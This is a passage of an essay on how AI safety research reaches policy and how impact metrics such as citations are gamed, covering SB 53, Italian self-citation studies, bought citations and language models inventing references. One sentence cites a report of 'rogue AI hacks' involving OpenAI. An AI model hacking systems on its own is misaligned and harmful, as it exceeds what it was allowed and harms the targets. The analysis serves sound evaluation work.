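Officials can use research to decide what to do, to understand a problem, or to defend a position they hold for other reasons. *Does citation matter?* (Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2018) calls these instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. For example, a regulator might require a different safeguard after reading that the usual one fails (instrumental), start to think of AI models as something thieves might steal (conceptual), or look for a study that supports a decision already made against a rule (symbolic).

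In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss (1979) argued that social science rarely determines a particular decision. For that to happen, officials must face a well-defined choice that depends on information, and clear findings must reach them in time without threatening strong political interests. More often, ideas spread gradually and change how people think about an issue. Weiss warned that wrong ideas can spread this way too. If AI safety research influences policy in the same way, its largest effects may be the hardest to trace to particular papers.

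Citations don't reliably distinguish these uses. Researchers who read 629 mentions of papers in policy documents classified 41% as attempts to support an argument and only 7.5% as building on the paper's content. Some of the 41% may not be symbolic, since an official whom a paper has persuaded will also cite it in support. But American politicians do seem to cite research selectively. Of the papers cited by congressional committees and politically aligned think tanks, only about 5% were cited by both the Democratic and the Republican side.

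Newson and colleagues looked for the influence of research in 86 documents on childhood obesity from the government of New South Wales, Australia. They often couldn't tell whether a cited paper had affected the policy, and they found research that officials had considered but not cited. Of the 27 documents that cited peer-reviewed obesity research, six were not public, so a database like Overton could not have included them. The study also left out cabinet briefings, which are confidential and may contain some of the most influential advice.

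### Reports that collect research for governments

Officials who can't read hundreds of papers can read reports that summarise a field. One is the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments. Governments nominate experts to advise on it, but the experts control its content.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) builds on that report to set out priorities for technical safety research. A committee of eight experts wrote a draft, which also drew on more than a dozen research agendas from companies, governments and academics. More than 100 people from 11 countries then discussed it at a conference in April 2025, and the organisers revised it several times in response to comments.

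Inclusion therefore depended on expert judgement instead of citation counts. Expert judgement is probably better for identifying useful research, but it has its own biases. The organisers wanted broad agreement, so they could easily have left out a promising idea that divided the participants. They also excluded policy research. And because Bengio sat on the Singapore committee, a topic's appearance in both documents doesn't count as two independent endorsements.

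### How company safety frameworks became law

Company safety frameworks went from a proposal to a legal requirement in about two years. In a typical framework, a company lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. It tests its models for these capabilities. As a model approaches a threshold, the company adds protections against theft and misuse, and it may promise to stop development or release if the protections aren't good enough.

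*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) gives a history of these policies. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 had published one. Nine of the 12 frameworks had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development.

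Similar language then appeared in regulation. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable levels of risk based on what their models can do. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk".

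METR has an interest in its own part of this history, and similar wording doesn't prove that one document led to another. In California, however, the link between expert advice and the law is explicit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June, presented the conclusions of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced major amendments to his bill, SB 53, that drew on the group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

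This looks like instrumental use and meets several of Weiss's conditions, since the governor had asked for the advice and it arrived while a bill was pending. But the use may have been partly symbolic. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, so Wiener had good reason to show that the new one followed the advice of the governor's own experts.

| Step | Public trace | What scholarly citations could record |
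| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Web publication | Papers that cite it, if the database can match the reference |
| First company framework, September 2023 | Company document | Papers that cite it, with the same problem |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | List of companies and promises | Papers about the commitments, but not who influenced them |
| California report, June 2025 | Report with named authors | Papers that cite it |
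| SB 53 amendments, July 2025 | Press release crediting the working group | Nothing about the link to the report |
| SB 53 becomes law, September 2025 | Text of the law | Papers about the law, but not who influenced it |

Citations could give a fair idea of how much academics discussed these frameworks, but would miss the decisions to make them compulsory. The amendments came only 22 days after the California report, before researchers had much chance to cite it. A policy database would also have trouble capturing this influence because laws don't usually cite their sources, so the best evidence is a press release that someone has to find and read.

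### The current rules and their limits

By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI. In the EU, the AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can choose to sign the Code of Practice to show compliance.

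California may go further. In November 2026, the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Its attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes as setting "speed limits". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere. Three of the 13 people who wrote that analysis also worked on the 2025 California report, so some of the experts have stayed involved after the law passed.

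An idea can be written into law without reducing risk. SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks but lets them choose their own thresholds, so a company could comply by setting a threshold that its models won't reach for years. Winshell reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also narrowed which employees are protected if they report dangers, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

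Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The law might have been expected to address this kind of incident. A researcher whose work contributed to SB 53 could fairly claim policy uptake, but not that the work helped with this incident.

The law may also change little at companies that already had frameworks. Suppose it covers seven companies. Five have frameworks, and the law raises the chance that each follows its own from 90% to 95%. Two have none, and the law raises the chance that each adopts and follows one from zero to 60%. On average, the law leads 1.45 more companies to follow a framework, and 1.2 of those come from the two that had none. To judge the law's effect, we should therefore look mainly at the companies that did least beforehand.

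### What would show that a rule lowered risk

The most direct evidence would be a decision a company made because of the rule. Internal records might show that it ran a test it had planned to skip, or delayed a release until a safeguard worked. Independent testers would then have to check whether the change made dangerous behaviour or misuse less likely, preferably using tests the company hadn't seen.

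Counting incidents before and after a law could mislead, because laws that require companies to report incidents also change how many are reported. If the true number fell from 100 to 80 a year while the share reported rose from 20% to 50%, the official count would double from 20 to 40. Researchers would need another source of data, such as reports from victims or security firms, to tell that the law was working.

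Comparing states wouldn't help much either. The same few companies sell the same models across the country, so a law in California can change what people in Texas use. As with news coverage, researchers could instead compare the same companies' progress on risks the law covers and risks it leaves out, though the companies might have planned to work on the covered risks first anyway.

A regulator could get around this problem by choosing at random which safety claims to audit. If a company makes 20 claims about a new model, the regulator could tell it in advance that auditors will check ten of them, then have independent testers examine all 20 after release. Over 15 such releases, this would give 150 audited claims and 150 unaudited ones. If 85% of the audited claims and 70% of the unaudited ones held up, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance, provided the claims were reasonably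 independent. This would show that audits make safeguards more reliable, but the amount of harm prevented would depend on which safeguards improved.

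## What happens when researchers and funders pursue the metrics

When a funder rewards citations, researchers know exactly what to prepare. Random audits work partly because companies lack this knowledge and can't tell which of their claims will be checked. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

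### Four ways the measure can fail

Suppose a funder gives grants to the 100 most-cited of 1,000 applicants. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the results could disappoint: selecting on noise, pushing the measure beyond the range where it worked, acting on something that isn't a cause, and gaming the measure.

Selecting on noise can happen even if applicants don't react to the metric. Citations depend partly on luck, so the top 100 will include many lucky people. If citations and impact have a correlation of 0.5 and both follow bell curves on a log scale, the grantees will be 1.76 standard deviations above average in citations but only 0.88 above average in impact. That is still much better than choosing at random, but within the chosen group the correlation falls to about 0.23, so using citations again to pick the best grantees would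 add little. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that this doesn't resemble what Goodhart was describing. That seems right, since citations are no worse a guide than they were before, and the funder needs better data rather than better incentives.

Citations may also stop tracking impact at extreme values. A funder might check citations against expert opinion for researchers with 50 to 500 citations, then use them to judge someone with 10,000. At that level, most of the citations could come from people building chatbots.

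Strict selection can also backfire when luck has a heavier tail than skill, as Denrell, Liu and Le Mens showed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for how strict a funder can be. If the error in a measure has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, a funder should never select a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between the measure and the goal. Even with $\rho = 0.99$ the limit is 14%, so our funder's 10% would be too strict. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation among the top scorers stays positive and shrinks extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. On a log scale, citations within one field and year look more like this second case. A funder who compares researchers of different ages and topics may move closer to the first.

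The funder could also mistake a correlate for a cause. If well-cited teams tend to have good publicity, the funder might pay for everyone's publicity, which would raise citations without changing the research. A less obvious case is working code, which may help a paper get both citations and users. Requiring all grantees to publish working code could increase real use. But code would then no longer explain any of the differences in their citations, so those differences would become a worse guide to impact. Manheim and Garrabrant's account allows for interventions like this, which improve the outcome but make the measure less accurate.

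Gaming citation counts does the most damage when only some people do it. If everyone's citations rise by 10%, the same 100 applicants get the grants. But if 50 otherwise average applicants buy enough citations to reach the top 100, they take half the grants, and the grantees' average advantage in impact falls from 0.88 standard deviations to 0.51.

### How Italian professors responded

Under a 2010 reform, anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor in Italy must first get a national qualification. In the sciences, candidates generally had to pass thresholds on two of three indicators: journal articles, citations and the h-index. The thresholds were initially the medians for people who already held the post, and candidates could count self-citations toward them.

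Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions*, examined whether scientists cited themselves more when metrics affected their careers. Their summary, *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*, describes data on 886 scientists in four fields from 2002 to 2014. Between 2011 and 2014, self-citations per article by assistant professors rose by 179% in managerial engineering, 73% in psychiatry and 33% in genetics. They did not rise significantly in applied economics, where citations did not count toward the qualification. This contrast is fairly good evidence that the rules affected self-citation, although it relies on a single comparison field.

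Researchers can also trade citations with colleagues. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) looked for this by measuring the share of citations to each country's papers that came from the same country. From 2008 to 2016, Italy's share rose by 8.3 percentage points to 30.7%, while the average rise across 11 rich countries, including Italy, was 4.0 points. Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 fields. If gaming explains all of the difference from the average, it produced about six in every 100 citations to Italian papers.

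International collaboration can raise this share too, but Italy's collaboration showed no unusual increase. Baccini and colleagues could not rule out that Italian researchers had moved to narrower topics with fewer outsiders to cite, though they think it implausible that this happened in most fields at once and only in Italy. Traag raises another possibility, that a country that publishes more will also cite itself more.

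The largest study of individuals suggests a smaller effect. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) followed 15,037 professors from 2008 to 2017. Self-citation rates were 9.5% higher after 2012, adjusting for the number of papers, co-authors and breadth of topics. The increase was 15% for assistant and associate professors who had not yet qualified and 3% for associate professors who had qualified for the top rank.

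This looks like a response to incentives, but part of the difference may be selection on noise. People who qualified in 2012 already had higher self-citation rates, which may have helped them qualify, so we would expect their rates to grow less afterwards. Full professors also increased their rates by 10%, although they had nothing left to qualify for. They may still have had an incentive, because professors who wanted to sit on the qualification committees also had to pass thresholds. The paper also notes that some of the increase may be legitimate, if people became more careful to credit their own relevant work.

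Two other studies complicate the picture:

- *The practice of self-citations* (2019) found the largest increase in arts and humanities, from 1.8 to 4.3 self-citations per article, although the qualification didn't count citations there. The study suggests that habits spread from other fields. It had few recent articles in these subjects, and a cause unrelated to the reform is also possible.
- D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, found that highly cited Italians cited themselves about as much as their German, French and Japanese peers. However, 2.1% of the Italians cited themselves more than others cited them, compared with 0.2–0.6% elsewhere. People this prominent also have little need to inflate their counts, so they are the wrong group for detecting a response to career thresholds.

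The evidence suggests that researchers do respond to the metrics, but modestly. Abramo and colleagues mention a Norwegian estimate that 11% of citations are self-citations. If the share is similar in Italy, a 9.5% increase in self-citations adds only about 1% to a typical citation total. Most professors near the middle of a ranking would hardly move, but the effect on candidates just below a threshold could be much larger.

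### Citations for sale

Buying citations could raise a researcher's citation count much further. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues invented an author at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 papers under that name. arXiv's registration rules kept the fictional author out, but the team uploaded the papers to three other preprint servers, after which the author's Google Scholar profile showed 380 citations and an h-index of 19. The team then bought another 50 citations from a company, which delivered them in five papers.

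*Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* had already demonstrated this weakness in 2012. Researchers posted fake documents on a university website and raised one real scholar's citation count from 862 to 1,297.

These experiments show that fraud is possible and cheap, but not that it is common. Ibrahim and colleagues also found real profiles that looked suspicious, including that of a scientist whom 45 papers each cited exactly 45 times. They propose checking for this pattern with an index, the largest number $n$ such that $n$ papers each cite the person at least $n$ times. A high value can have an innocent explanation, since a pioneer may have many papers worth citing together.

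A funder could filter out fake citations by switching to a more selective database, such as Scopus. Five authors with suspicious citation profiles lost 96% of their peak-year citations when counted there, but similar authors with normal profiles also lost 43%. In AI safety, where much work appears as preprints, the switch would remove many genuine citations along with the fake ones.

Citation counts matter to some employers. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed staff at ten leading universities, and most respondents said they considered citations when evaluating candidates. But only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, and those who care about citations may have been more likely to reply.

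### References that language models invent or choose

Language models can distort citations even when no one is trying to game them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles that don't exist (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026). Typing errors and database gaps left some references unmatched even before chatbots, so the team counted only the increase above that earlier level. They estimate that papers in four large collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025. About 79% of the invented references in arXiv submissions passed moderation, and 85% of those in a sample of biology preprints remained in the journal version.

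Fabricated citations also appear in papers at AI conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) found them in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

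Invented references usually add nothing to a real paper's citation count, so their direct effect on rankings is probably small, although Google Scholar did credit Ibrahim's fictional author with citations to papers that nobody had written. The real papers that language models recommend matter more. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the real works that ten models cited had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields.

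Models might cite famous papers because they saw them more often in training, so Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested whether models would agree on favourites without signs of fame. Eleven models saw random sets of 30 real papers on one machine learning topic, with false authors and dates and no citation counts, and could cite at most ten. The most cited tenth of the papers got 23–30% of the citations, compared with 16% under random choice. Models from different companies largely preferred the same papers, and even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the concentration above the random level.

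Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no detectable shared preference. But one of them did most of the experts' work, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general. The models may also have agreed because some of the abstracts were better.

Whichever explanation is right, the finding weakens the wisdom-of-crowds argument for citations, since a thousand authors who ask similar models for references aren't judging independently. The models' preferences were also predictable from the papers' text, so an author could game citations in a new way, by rewriting an abstract until models tended to pick the paper.

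### What AI safety programmes count

We can infer little about AI safety funders from academic employers' use of citations, because funders may use other measures. In 2024, MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, surveyed alumni of its first four rounds and got 72 replies, a 46% response rate. Its report covers jobs, publications, collaborators and new organisations, but gives no citation counts. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since starting the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a LessWrong post.

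MATS also asked respondents what would have happened without the programme. Of those who responded, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have appeared, and one said the evaluator Apollo Research would not exist. These answers address counterfactual impact more directly than a citation count does, but they come from people who benefited from the programme and chose to reply.

Such figures could mislead a funder who rewarded programmes for them, though reporting them is not evidence of gaming. A programme could raise its employment rate by admitting people who would have got safety jobs anyway, or its publication rate by encouraging everyone to write a short post. Job categories can also be unclear. One of the three alumni whom MATS lists as working on capabilities described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

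Some donors could have used the citation counts in Riedel and Deibel's database. To find out whether safety researchers respond when donors use citation counts, we would need something like the Italian reform: a funder that announces a rule, and a similar group of researchers the rule doesn't affect.

### Using citations once, without warning

A funder might try to avoid gaming by checking citations only once, before anyone knows they will matter. Some forum users have considered this idea. It makes more sense for forum posts than for papers, because forum writers have had little reason to seek citations, while academics have had career incentives to seek them for decades.

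An unannounced check would also leave the problems that gaming doesn't cause. Criticism would still count the same as approval. Suppose a few famous papers propose a method, dozens of others extend it, and a large, careful test then finds that it barely works. The paper reporting that test may be the most useful of all, but it gets few citations because researchers lose interest in the method.

The check would still find some important work, because the most cited papers in a subfield often introduced one of its main ideas. It seems a reasonable way to make a reading list, but it would work at most once for awarding grants, since the next applicants would know what the funder had counted.

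### Remedies

Expert panels are harder to target than citation counts. Traag suggests that the unpredictability of peer review may be a strength, because applicants can't easily tell what will please reviewers. But it also makes panels imprecise, and applicants can still pursue reputation.

Another common suggestion is to combine several indicators. Baccini and colleagues argue that Italy shows this doesn't work, since candidates there faced three indicators and then a committee. But Italy is a poor test of combining different measures, because candidates needed only two of the three indicators and two were based on citations, so someone could pass by raising citations alone. A better mix would include things the applicant doesn't control, such as whether an independent team could run the code.

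Seeber and colleagues recommend excluding self-citations, as do D'Antuono and Ciavarella. This is easy and would have removed the simplest tactic in Italy. *The practice of self-citations* argues that exclusion is unfair, because readers sometimes need an author's earlier work to understand the new paper. Exclusion may also leave researchers with some of the benefit of citing themselves. Abramo and colleagues cite an estimate that each self-citation leads to about three citations from other people within five years, although authors may cite themselves more when their work is already attracting interest.

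Funders could also make part of a grant depend on a review after five years, when reviewers could check whether the result had held up and whether anyone had used it. Traag describes a comparison of national research systems, which concluded that judging research afterwards, combined with generous core funding for institutions, may be the most efficient arrangement. But five years is a long time in AI, and new researchers need money before they have results to review. As a compromise, funders could support small projects on a panel's judgement and reserve larger grants for people whose earlier work had passed a later review.

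Assessing whole organisations could protect people who do useful work that nobody cites, such as maintaining software. But organisations often pass the pressure on to individuals. UK universities, for example, run mock versions of the national assessment to find staff who could score better.

Many institutions have signed agreements to change how they assess research. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, called on them to stop using journals' average citation counts to judge individual work. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which began in Europe in 2022, asks its members to rely mainly on qualitative judgement and use numbers only as support. But Traag notes that universities have continued to use journal averages in promotion decisions. Even if institutions complied fully and changed how they choose work, a safety funder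 would still need to check whether the chosen work reduced risk.

### How people would game adoption and policy counts

A funder who gave up on citations might reward mentions in system cards instead. Researchers would then have a reason to design tests that developers like to report, which tend to be those that make their models look safe. Benchmarks whose scores rise with general capability would be especially attractive. A developer could also run a friendly researcher's test once, list it, and ignore the result, so researchers with friends at large companies would gain the most.

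Policy citations might be even easier to inflate. Think tanks wrote many of the documents in Overton that cite research, so an organisation that publishes both papers and policy briefs could cite its own papers in its briefs. Researchers could also send short submissions to every government consultation, hoping the final reports will list them.

Rewarding research that changed decisions would be harder to game. The funder could ask each applicant for one case in which a developer or official acted differently because of the research, then ask that person what they would have done without it. A false claim would need the cooperation of someone outside the applicant's organisation. People may still exaggerate to help a colleague, and this method favours research with quick, visible effects over ideas that spread slowly. To reduce exaggeration, the funder could pick a few cases at random and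 ask for documents from the time of the decision. To support slower-spreading ideas, it could set aside some money for work that a panel values but nobody has used yet.
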